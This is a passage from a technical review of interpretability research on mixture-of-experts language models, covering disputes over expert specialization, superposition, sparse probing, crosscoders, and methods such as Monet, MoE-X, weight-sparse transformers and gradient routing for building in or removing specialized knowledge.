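Differences between models can't explain the whole dispute, because Herbst, Lasy and Wang, Xu and their colleagues all studied OLMoE. They measured different things on different tokens.

| Study | What it measured | On which tokens | Proposed specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | What an expert outputs | Its 40 strongest sequences | One narrow task |
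| Lasy and colleagues | What makes the router select an expert | All tokens | Unrelated features |
| Ye and colleagues | The top expert in each of nine layers | All tokens | A shared role, for whole paths |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Which experts a text uses most | Whole prompts and answers | Similar hidden states |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Average router probabilities | Mostly the last token of a question | Little, apart from a shared core |

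Several of these conclusions can be true at once. An expert might receive many kinds of token, respond strongly to only one of them, and belong to a path whose tokens all have a similar role. Each study's conclusion is wrong mainly when applied to everything an expert does.

Some of the apparent conflict also comes from the word "specialize", which can mean that an expert is important for a subject or that it handles nothing else. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) calls an expert exclusive to a language if that language dominates the expert's use among the languages compared. Such an expert could still process a lot of computer code or numbers, which the comparison leaves out. Lasy and colleagues similarly point out that an expert could process Spanish often even if Spanish were only a small part of the text it handles.

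Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, try to reconcile the two sides by looking inside the experts. On a given token, a neuron with activation *a* and output weights *w*, in an expert with router weight *p*, adds a vector of length

*p* |*a*| |*w*|

to the layer's output. They combined these lengths over many tokens to rank the neurons in each layer of six models, for nine kinds of text. These included chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each in two formats, and computer code.

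Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% by chance. Within an expert, the neurons that mattered were also shared between samples of the same kind much more than chance would predict, so the overlap isn't only due to similar texts using the same experts.

Many of the selected neurons mattered for only one kind of text. For any given kind, most of these neurons were in 13% to 23% of the experts, depending on the model, but the same experts also served other kinds of text. The router tended to send each kind of text to experts that had a relatively large share of that kind's neurons (the typical correlation was 0.37 to 0.67). The correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.38 after Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert runs.

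This can explain why the OLMoE paper found that different domains use different experts, while other papers found no experts dedicated to a domain. A domain can make some experts more likely to be selected even if no expert is reserved for it. The account doesn't settle what the neurons compute, because the measure reflects only the size of a contribution.

Zhou and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and free-form texts with the same kind of content shared only 35% of their top neurons, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. This strengthens the suspicion that the standing committee partly reflects the multiple-choice format used for all nine domains.

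### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The sharpest remaining disagreement is over whether an expert performs one narrow task or handles several unrelated features. To resolve it, researchers could sample from all the tokens that each expert in a few layers of OLMoE receives, including those for which the expert's output is small. They could then switch off the expert for one group of tokens at a time and measure how much worse the model predicts the text that follows. As a control, they would switch off another expert with a similar router weight on the same tokens.

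If each expert has one narrow task, nearly all the damage from switching it off should occur on tokens that fit its label. If experts handle bundles of tasks, switching off the expert for bruises and diodes should hurt predictions about both. If there is a shared core, switching off its experts should hurt predictions in every subject, both in the middle of a text and at the last token, and do more damage than switching off experts outside the core that are used equally often. Researchers could test the claim about paths by checking whether an expert's effect on a token depends on which experts processed that token in earlier layers.

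Even if the damage covers several unrelated topics, the expert might have only one job. Lasy and colleagues raise the possibility that an expert groups tokens that need the same operation, even if they look unrelated to us. Researchers could compare the vectors that the expert adds for bruises and for diodes, and test whether swapping them changes the model's predictions. If the predictions stay the same, the expert has one job that we failed to recognize; otherwise, it has at least two.

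## Are neurons inside experts easier to interpret than neurons in a dense network?

Even if an expert handles many unrelated features, each of its neurons might still respond to just one. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than dense ones, because dense models do unnecessary computation for inactive neurons.

### The cost of an idle neuron

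A dense layer does the same amount of arithmetic for every neuron on every token, whether or not the neuron is active. For example, the model has to calculate the activation of a neuron that responds only to German even on French text, where the neuron is useless.

Suppose ten features each appear on one token in 1,000. Ten dedicated neurons would take ten times as much arithmetic as one shared neuron, even though each would be idle 99.9% of the time. If idle neurons required no arithmetic, both arrangements would take about the same amount, because the shared neuron would be active on about 1% of tokens and each dedicated neuron on 0.1%. The dedicated neurons would also avoid interference, so there would be little reason for features to share a neuron.

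Mixture-of-experts models can skip idle neurons only by skipping whole experts. In OLMoE, the average expert runs on an eighth of all tokens. If a feature is present on 1 token in 1,000, it would be present on only 8 in 1,000 of that expert's tokens, even if the router sent every token with the feature there. In the on-off calculation with two features and one dimension, sharing gives a loss 500 times lower than leaving a feature out when features are present on 1 token in 1,000, and 62 times lower when they are present on 8 in 1,000. Routing therefore weakens the case for sharing but doesn't remove it. Elhage and colleagues considered the assumption that idle neurons use no compute too optimistic, and they did not know how close real models could come to it.

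The prediction is about models that do the same amount of arithmetic per token. Under that condition, a mixture-of-experts model has more neurons in total than a dense model, which could reduce superposition by itself. Comparing models with the same total number of neurons or dimensions tests whether the division into experts also reduces it.

### Experts in the toy model

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson made the second comparison with four toy networks that had to store 100 equally important features. Each network had 20 dimensions in total, and each expert worked like the dense toy model.

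| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts used per input | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense network stored the most features per dimension. The networks with experts tended to stop at about one feature per dimension, and the measured number fell as the number of experts rose.

Part of this trend may come from the measure, which is

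(1/*k*) Σ *p*ₑ |*W*ₑ|² / *m*, summed over the experts

where *k* is the number of experts used per input, *m* is the number of dimensions per expert, and |*W*ₑ|² is the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions in expert *e*. The paper describes *p*ₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average weight in the output. The probabilities add up to *k*, but the weights add up to 1. If the researchers used the weights, the results are too low by a factor of 2 for ten experts and 5 for twenty. The comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts is unaffected, because *k* is 1 in both.

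The networks with experts stored fewer features, and their loss was higher than the dense network's at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the difference shrank as the number of experts grew. But the dense network used four or five times as many dimensions on each input. In smaller networks that all used the same number of dimensions per input, adding experts lowered the average loss. Less superposition therefore made performance worse when the total size was fixed, but not when the amount of computation was fixed.

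Dividing the dimensions among experts didn't eliminate superposition. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, on 100 features. Each network had enough dimensions for every feature, but 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of overlap, and only 14 had more than two. One likely reason is that each input went to a single expert, which had to recover every feature present. If any two features can occur together, the router can't simply give each expert ten features of its own.

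In principle, a network could avoid superposition by having a separate expert for every combination of features. With 100 features and at most five present at once, that would take about 75 million experts.

When an expert represented a feature without overlap with other features, the router tended to send inputs with that feature to that expert. Experts with one such feature received about 10% of all inputs, but 67% of inputs where that feature was the only one present.

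Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson also looked in networks with two or three features for the sharp boundaries that separate ignored, shared and dedicated features in dense toy models. With more than one expert, the changes were mostly gradual. Elhage and colleagues had seen the sharp boundaries as a reason for hope, because if superposition disappears abruptly, training might be able to push a network into a state without any. Gradual change weakens that hope, since some superposition may always remain.

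These results don't directly measure whether neurons are monosemantic, because the paper calls a feature monosemantic if it overlaps little with other features, even if it is spread over several neurons, as in the rotated "cup" and "left" example. As in the dense toy model, nothing makes the features align with individual neurons.

### Testing single neurons in language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced *k*-sparse probing, a method for testing how many neurons in a language model it takes to recognize a given feature.

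To probe for verbs, for example, researchers collect tokens that are verbs and tokens that aren't, and record every neuron's activation on each. They rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two groups and keep the top *k*. Then they train a linear probe on those neurons alone and measure its F1 score on new tokens. If one neuron does almost as well as 64, the model has a neuron whose activation closely tracks whether a token is a verb. If the score is low for one neuron and high for 64, the information is spread across several neurons.

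Herbst and colleagues applied this method to six dense and six mixture-of-experts models, using 58 concepts. The concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents, 20 elements of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, they started with 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and trained probes that used 1 to 64 neurons. They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, then reported the best result in each model.

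The mixture-of-experts models scored higher for nearly every concept. The gap was largest when the probes used a single neuron and narrowed as they used more. Average scores in the main comparisons ranged from about 0.8 to 1, so even the dense models had a fairly good neuron for a typical concept.

Most of these comparisons matched models by the number of parameters used per token. To check whether total size explained the difference in scores, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, with the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. OLMoE still scored higher, so they concluded that sparse routing, rather than the number of parameters, was the main reason.

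Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Qwen3-30B, which uses about 6% of its experts per token, scored noticeably higher than Mixtral, which uses 25%.

### How many neurons were in the running?

Reporting the neuron that best matches each concept favors the model with more neurons. A concept is more likely to have a good match among a million neurons than among 100,000, even if the typical neuron is equally polysemantic in both models.

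We can count the candidate neurons from the published designs by multiplying layers, experts per layer and neurons per expert. OLMoE has 16 × 64 × 1,024, or about 1.05 million. The last column of the table shows the probability that the best neuron would be in the mixture-of-experts model if every neuron in both models were equally likely to be the best.

| Mixture-of-experts model | Dense model | Neurons in experts | Neurons in dense model | Expected wins for the first model |
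|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | OLMo-1B | 1.05 million | 0.13 million | 89% |
| OLMoE | OLMo-7B | 1.05 million | 0.35 million | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | 4.72 million | 0.35 million | 93% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.69 million | 0.23 million | 95% |
| Mixtral | Pythia-12B | 3.67 million | 0.74 million | 83% |

OLMoE would thus beat OLMo-1B on about 52 of the 58 concepts even if its neurons were no better, so winning on nearly every concept is much weaker evidence than it seems. OLMo-7B has roughly as many parameters as OLMoE, but OLMoE still has three times as many neurons.

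The number of candidates probably explains less of the gap. If neurons' scores followed a bell curve, tripling the number of neurons would raise the expected best score only from about 4.7 to 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, but Gurnee and colleagues provide a rough check. They probed dense Pythia models with about 12,000 to 524,000 neurons. Scores for parts of speech hardly changed with model size, and for some of the simplest text properties, the smallest models even seemed to need fewer neurons. For other features, such as programming languages, single neurons did better in larger models. Extra candidates could therefore matter for some of Herbst and colleagues' concepts, but probably not much for parts of speech.

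The number of neurons also can't explain why Qwen3-30B did better than Mixtral, since it has only 29% more.

### What the router has already done

A bigger problem is that Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. This makes sense for learning what an expert's neurons do when they run, but it makes the comparison with dense models uneven.

Suppose a router sends 40% of verbs and 5% of other tokens to one expert. Of the 2,500 verbs and 2,500 other tokens in the test collection, the expert would receive 1,000 verbs and 125 others. A probe that ignored the neurons and always answered "verb" would be right for 89% of these tokens and miss none of the verbs, giving an F1 score of 0.94 instead of the 0.67 it would get on balanced tokens. In describing their method, Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the tokens after routing. If they didn't rebalance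 them, choosing the best expert would favor experts whose tokens the router had already mostly sorted.

Even a neuron that perfectly separates verbs from other tokens in this expert would miss the 1,500 verbs that were routed to other experts. Its F1 score would be 1 on the expert's own tokens but only 0.57 on the whole collection. A neuron in a dense network has to recognize verbs wherever they occur. Tracking all the verbs in the mixture-of-experts model would require neurons in several experts.

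Testing on fewer tokens also makes the scores noisier. In Qwen3-30B, the average expert would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, and the researchers set aside a quarter of each expert's tokens for testing, or about 78. If every probe had a 90% chance of being right on each token, about 1 in 3,700 would get all 78 right. Qwen3-30B has 6,144 experts, so one or two would probably get a perfect score by luck. A layer of a dense model is tested on 1,250 tokens, which makes such luck practically impossible. The experts aren't all equally good, but picking the highest score favors lucky ones. The description doesn't mention using a separate set of tokens to choose the best expert, which would remove this advantage.

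These problems also affect the comparison between Qwen3-30B and Mixtral. Qwen3-30B has 24 times as many experts to choose from, and the average expert in Mixtral would be tested on four times as many tokens. Mixtral is also the only model in the study that uses a quarter of its experts for each token, and it was run at reduced numerical precision. Its lower scores therefore can't show that routing sparsity caused the difference.

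A fairer test would also sort the dense model's tokens into the groups that OLMoE's routers create, probe the model separately on each group, and report its best score. Researchers would also need to compare the same number of candidate neurons from each model, balance the tokens in each group, and choose the best neuron on one set of tokens and score it on another. If the gap disappeared, it would have come from sorting the tokens rather than from cleaner neurons.

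The results so far show that a single neuron can often identify a concept once the router has narrowed down the tokens, but not that neurons in experts are generally less polysemantic.

### A good detector can still be polysemantic

A high score would be weak evidence of monosemanticity even in a fair test. It shows that a neuron can distinguish the chosen examples, but the neuron may also respond to things the examples don't include.

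Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished a two-word phrase such as "prime factors" from phrases that shared only one of its words. In a much wider range of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but these titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came mainly from section titles, which were rare among the negative examples, so the score was misleading.

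A low score for one neuron doesn't prove superposition either. A model might recognize athletes with separate neurons for separate sports, each with a clear meaning. A probe would then need several neurons to recognize athletes in general.

Herbst and colleagues' single-neuron probes also yield at most 58 winning neurons per model, out of a million or more in OLMoE. Finding good detectors among them is little evidence about the typical neuron. Testing a random sample of neurons from each model on a wide range of text would address the question more directly.

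Scores that try to measure polysemanticity directly have a different problem. They usually count a neuron as polysemantic if it responds to inputs with unrelated meanings, but the neuron may be responding to a word those inputs share. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compared neuron activity on pairs of sentences in nine dense models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Activity was more similar when the sentences used one word in two senses than when they used two words with the same meaning. In a test of GPT-2 with ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word.

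This doesn't mean that 57% of those neurons are monosemantic. After correcting for shared words, the researchers reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that the standard score had flagged as polysemantic. They consider these figures a lower bound because they corrected only for the neurons most closely tied to each word.

The correction could matter more when comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models. If a router sends "bank" in financial texts to one expert and "bank" in texts about rivers to another, neurons in each expert will receive only one sense of the word. A neuron in either expert could then get a lower polysemanticity score than a dense neuron that responds to both senses. Nobody has tested how large this effect is, since the nine models were all dense.

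Sparse autoencoder features can also mix meanings. In GPT-2 and a Pythia model, 18–36% of the features active on ambiguous words responded similarly to both senses. One feature responded to both senses of 232 different words and was active on almost half of all inputs, although it was automatically labeled as a feature for words about sound or scale.

### Comparing the models' features

Researchers can also compare the features of two models, rather than testing neurons one at a time, by using a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. The crosscoder converts both models' activations on the same token into a single list of coefficients, one per feature, and reconstructs each model's activations from that list. Each feature has a separate vector in each model. If the vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the feature counts as belonging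 only to the first.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with five layers each. Both used the same number of parameters per token and were trained on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, computer code and simple stories. The researchers then trained a crosscoder on the output of the third layer.

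| Where the feature appears | Number of features | How often it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 18,940 | – |
| Dense model only | 3,226 | Less often than shared features |
| Mixture-of-experts model only | 910 | More often than shared features |

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learned fewer but more specialized features. The smaller number resembles the toy result, but how often the features were active doesn't fit well with specialization. A narrow feature, such as one for the names of chemicals, should rarely be active, but the features found only in the mixture-of-experts model were active relatively often. Some of them might just indicate which expert processed the token, but the researchers did not examine what any of the features meant.

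The counts are also uncertain. The first crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular. The researchers took this as a sign that it overestimated how much the models had in common, so they required some features to have the same direction in both. But we would expect perpendicular directions even for a feature that both models have, because nothing in separate training makes the directions match. Rotating a model's residual stream, for example, changes every direction without changing what the model does. Among the features that the final crosscoder classified as shared without requiring the same direction, some had exactly opposite directions in the two models.

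Crosscoders can count too many features as shared, or too few. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) cites earlier work showing that standard crosscoders are biased toward shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations lowers the error more than one that helps rebuild only one model's. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a common way of keeping the coefficients sparse can make shared features look as if they belong to only one model. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati used a method meant to avoid the second problem, but their features still didn't fall into three clearly separated groups, so the counts depend on where they drew the boundaries.

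Even with reliable counts, we would not know whether neurons in experts are easier to interpret. The crosscoder analyzes the output of the whole layer, which combines the contributions of all the layer's active neurons. The same output features could come from neurons with one job each or from neurons that each contribute to many features.

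## Can specialization be built into a network, and at what cost?

Any specialization among the experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model arises because it helps the model predict text. Researchers have also tried to design networks to specialize by making units smaller and more numerous, limiting how many neurons or connections a network uses, adding competition to the loss, and deciding in advance which part of the network learns what. Only the last method lets the designer choose where a capability goes. The others are meant to produce units that are easier to interpret, whatever those units end up doing.

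### More and smaller units

An expert that processes an eighth of all text can hardly specialize narrowly, so one remedy is to use far more experts. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many experts separately would take too much memory. In PEER, an earlier architecture whose experts have one neuron each, a million experts would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer.

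Monet stores 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves instead. A lower half computes neuron activations from the residual stream, and an upper half turns them into an output. Any lower half can combine with any upper half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts with 1/512 of the parameters needed to store each expert separately. A second version, which performed better, splits each expert into left and right halves.

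The experts overlap heavily because each half belongs to 512 of them. One router scores the lower halves, another scores the upper halves, and an expert's weight is the product of its two scores. If the routers pick lower halves 3 and 5 and upper halves 7 and 9, all four combinations run, even if only two are useful. Monet also lacks the usual saving in computation, because the layer computes every half for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero.

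On eight benchmarks, the better version of Monet scored 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points below dense models with slightly fewer parameters. In return, Park and colleagues could remove some knowledge by deleting experts. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered accuracy on chemistry questions by 5.5 points and usually changed accuracy in other subjects by about a point. Deleting the law experts lowered accuracy on law questions by only 0.8 points. The 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Monet answer about 35% of these questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove.

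The results for programming languages are stronger. The researchers measured how often a Monet model trained on code solved a problem at least once in 100 attempts. Deleting the Python experts lowered this rate by 30.6 percentage points for Python and by an average of 1.1 points for five other languages. JavaScript was harder to separate, with a drop of 9.1 points.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, gave each expert a single neuron, so it reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction back. The router represents each token and expert as a vector in a 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose vectors are closest in direction to the token's.

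They describe these experts as monosemantic by construction, but each expert reads one direction and writes one direction, just as every neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer does. From the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promotes most, they judged that only about 15% of the experts had words clearly belonging to one category, such as European capitals or words for time. About 65% were moderately polysemantic, and most of the rest handled very common tokens or turned one kind of word into another.

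The clear specialists affect the output. Shifting the router toward an expert for words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Blocking one expert for time words lowered their probability by 34%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. That control is weak because each layer makes only 12 selections from 1,024 experts per token, so a random expert would usually have been idle anyway.

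A standard router allowed comparable steering, so the geometric router isn't necessary for this kind of control. The standard router also had a slightly lower perplexity, 32.8 compared with 33.9. But the geometric router lets researchers find related experts from their positions without first running text through the model. The models have only 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained on a single collection of Wikipedia articles.

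### Splitting neurons without adding parameters

Neurons, like experts, can be split into smaller units. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split each neuron of a partly trained network into two or more sub-neurons. Each sub-neuron keeps some of the original neuron's input connections, and sub-neurons from the same neuron share no inputs. The output connections have to be copied, which adds weights, so the researchers delete the smallest weights until the number of nonzero weights is back to its original value, then continue training.

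Their simplest task has 32 on-off inputs in eight groups of four, and the network must report whether all four inputs in at least one group are on. With eight hidden neurons, accuracy depended on how the researchers split them.

| Network with the same number of nonzero weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight neurons, not split | 78.7% |
| Sixteen sub-neurons, inputs divided at random | 88.7% |
| Sixteen sub-neurons, each group of inputs kept together | 99.4% |

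Random splitting gave about half of the improvement. It helps because it makes full collisions between groups rarer. Two groups can fully collide in a sub-neuron only if it receives all eight of their inputs. If each sub-neuron receives a random fraction 1/*α* of the inputs, the probability of this is about 1/*α*⁸. Splitting also multiplies the number of neurons by *α*, so the expected number of full collisions falls by a factor of about *α*⁷, or 128 when each neuron is split in two.

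Random splitting also breaks up groups of inputs that belong together. A random half of the 32 inputs includes all four members of a given group only about 5% of the time, so on average fewer than one of the 16 sub-neurons would receive the whole group. This may explain why random splitting did worse here.

Kong and colleagues also found that splitting increased feature capacity, as defined earlier, and that this increase correlated with the gain in accuracy. On image classification, splits based on the network's apparent features did no better than random ones, although both beat the unsplit network. So either the method for finding features failed, or most of the benefit comes from giving features fewer chances to collide. The gains shrank as the number of neurons grew, unless the number of image classes grew too.

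This method improves accuracy without adding nonzero weights, but it adds activations, and current hardware may not run such sparse networks faster. The experiments used small classifiers, most with one hidden layer, and no transformers. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons only to make a network easier to interpret. It replaces a polysemantic neuron in a trained network with one sub-unit per concept and aims to leave the network's behavior unchanged.

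### Sparser activity

Even in a model with many experts, most of an expert's neurons may be active on every token it processes. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a model designed to reduce this activity. Its experts use the ReLU activation function, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and its router favors experts in which few neurons would be active.

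Counting the active neurons directly would mean running every expert. The router instead treats each expert's weights as random draws from a normal distribution. If the weighted sums in an expert then have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for the current token, the expected number of active neurons is

*D* Φ(*μ*/*σ*)

where *D* is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The router picks the experts for which this number is lowest. Its scores tracked the real counts closely, with a correlation stronger than −0.95.

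The researchers tested the design on models that predict the text of chess games, where the board position has known properties that neurons could represent. To compute the coverage score, they found the neuron that best detects each property and averaged these neurons' F1 scores. The reconstruction score measures how well the position can be rebuilt from the activations. All the models in the table used the same number of parameters per token.

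| Chess model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, better-scoring version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The two models at the bottom have 16,384 neurons in the layer, while the dense models have 4,096. A high coverage score is easier to reach with more candidates, as in Herbst and colleagues' comparison. The comparison between MoE-X and the Switch Transformer doesn't have this problem. Their coverage hardly differed, but MoE-X had clearly better reconstruction.

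Nearly all of that improvement came from the ReLU. Adding it to the Switch Transformer raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 and cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The special router added only 0.011. But the ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so sparse activity may help only if a layer also has many neurons.

Monet, whose name stands for a mixture of monosemantic experts, scored below the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't work independently because their scores depend on each other. This test covered only chess and used one set of measures, so it doesn't contradict the deletion results, but it suggests that having more experts is not enough.

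In language models, the researchers had an automatic system explain 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and test the explanations on new text. The small MoE-X model did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and a larger MoE-X did better. The small model had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for a dense GPT-2 and 18.4 for a Switch Transformer. The Switch Transformer is the fairer comparison, because the small MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and the dense model used 124 million. That comparison suggests that MoE-X is slightly worse at predicting text at this size. The larger MoE-X had a lower perplexity than its Switch counterpart on two of four test sets.

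### Fewer connections

A neuron with thousands of connections is hard to understand even if it responds to only one thing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained transformers on Python code with nearly all their weights at zero. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in every matrix, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Béna and Goodman found that moderately sparse connections between two groups of neurons did little for specialization, but Gao and colleagues' restriction is far more severe and applies to every neuron.

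The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. A circuit is a set of neurons and other units, together with the connections between them. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when all other units were held at their average activity. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Switching off only the units in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

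The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for double quotation marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

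Understanding a circuit this well let Gao and colleagues predict errors. In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all previous tokens. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and tests confirmed this. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

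The circuits are still connected to the rest of the network. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections, and the task uses 9 of them. Some units respond to only one thing throughout the training text, but others don't, especially in circuits for harder tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found understandable roles for a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights, far more than in dense models, but a weight can still have different roles in different circuits.

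Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its loss and interpretability, much as splitting neurons did for Kong and colleagues. But Gao and colleagues don't expect their method to produce a frontier model.

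They are exploring a way around this by training a sparse model together with an existing dense one, using added layers that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

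### Competition through the loss

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, added competition to an ordinary image classifier without a separate router. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest activity stays on. A softmax of the modules' activity gives each one a probability, and training minimizes

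*L* = *L*ₜₐₛₖ + 0.1 × (average entropy for one image − entropy of the average)

Entropy is 0 when one module has all the probability and reaches ln 4, or 1.39, when all four have equal shares. The first term in brackets favors a clear choice of module for each image, and the second favors equal use of the modules over the whole batch, as load balancing does in language models. Neither term uses the image's label.

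On a set of 100 image classes, the network with four modules reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between the choice of module and the class rose from 0.04 to 0.65, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four modules. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

The evidence from ablation is weaker. The researchers assigned each class to the module that most often handled it, then switched off one module at a time. In the layer they used for the main comparison, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on a module's own classes and 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0, compared with 10.6 in the ordinary network. A clear difference appeared only in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. The large increase in mutual information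 is therefore better evidence of which module is most active than of which module the network depends on.

Competition made modules usable on their own. When all modules stayed on during training, they still became associated with different classes, but the network performed worse when only one was left on afterward. Rossigneux and Haroun tested mainly small networks and applied the method to at most three layers. They say this is too little evidence to claim that a whole network has become modular.

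### Assignment by the designer

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer specify what a module should contain, such as everything about viruses, which none of the methods above allows. It does this by controlling which parameters learn from which data. The network computes its output as usual, but when training works backward to find how each weight should change, the software sets some of the gradients to zero, depending on the example. If it blocks every path except the one through a chosen region, only weights on that path learn from the example.

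In one small test, a network learned to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild them. Training directed what it learned from the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and what it learned from 5–9 to the other 16, with a penalty on large values. A separate decoder given only the second 16 numbers could rebuild 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for all images of 0–4. This separation doesn't arise automatically, since a network trained on only one set of digits can normally rebuild the other set quite well.

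The method also works on a single dimension of a language model. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues directed what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to the first dimension of the residual stream in 13 layers. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", although they had not directed learning from those words there. Raising the dimension's value made the model write about California.

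The researchers call this effect absorption. Once a region contains a useful feature, that feature is also active on related examples without labels. This reduces the error on those examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same feature. Absorption requires the region to help process the unlabeled examples. When the researchers tried separate experts for labeled and unlabeled stories, the expert for unlabeled stories learned the unwanted material from them.

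Absorption gives gradient routing an advantage over simply removing unwanted data. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the chosen neurons removed more of the ability than leaving the labeled stories out of training. However, the method also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data they had directed to those neurons.

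In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers directed 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and even more, by 1.94, on ordinary text, so they clearly contained more than virology. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two biology examples, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

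*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by blocking changes to parameters instead of signals between layers. Its technique, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and treats each example in one of three ways.

| Label of the example | What the network uses | What learns from it |
|---|---|---|
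| Unwanted subject | Everything | Only the reserved parameters |
| Other subject | Everything except the reserved parameters | Only the other parameters |
| No label | Everything | Everything |

The method in the second row prepares the model to work without the reserved parameters, which are set to zero after training. Researchers used it to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. Reaching the same general performance took about 6% more computation.

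The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the loss of a model that had never had biology removed. A model trained with the strictest data filtering also needed 92 million, so masking did about as well as never showing the model the data. A model whose biology knowledge was suppressed after training, using a standard method, needed only 13 million.

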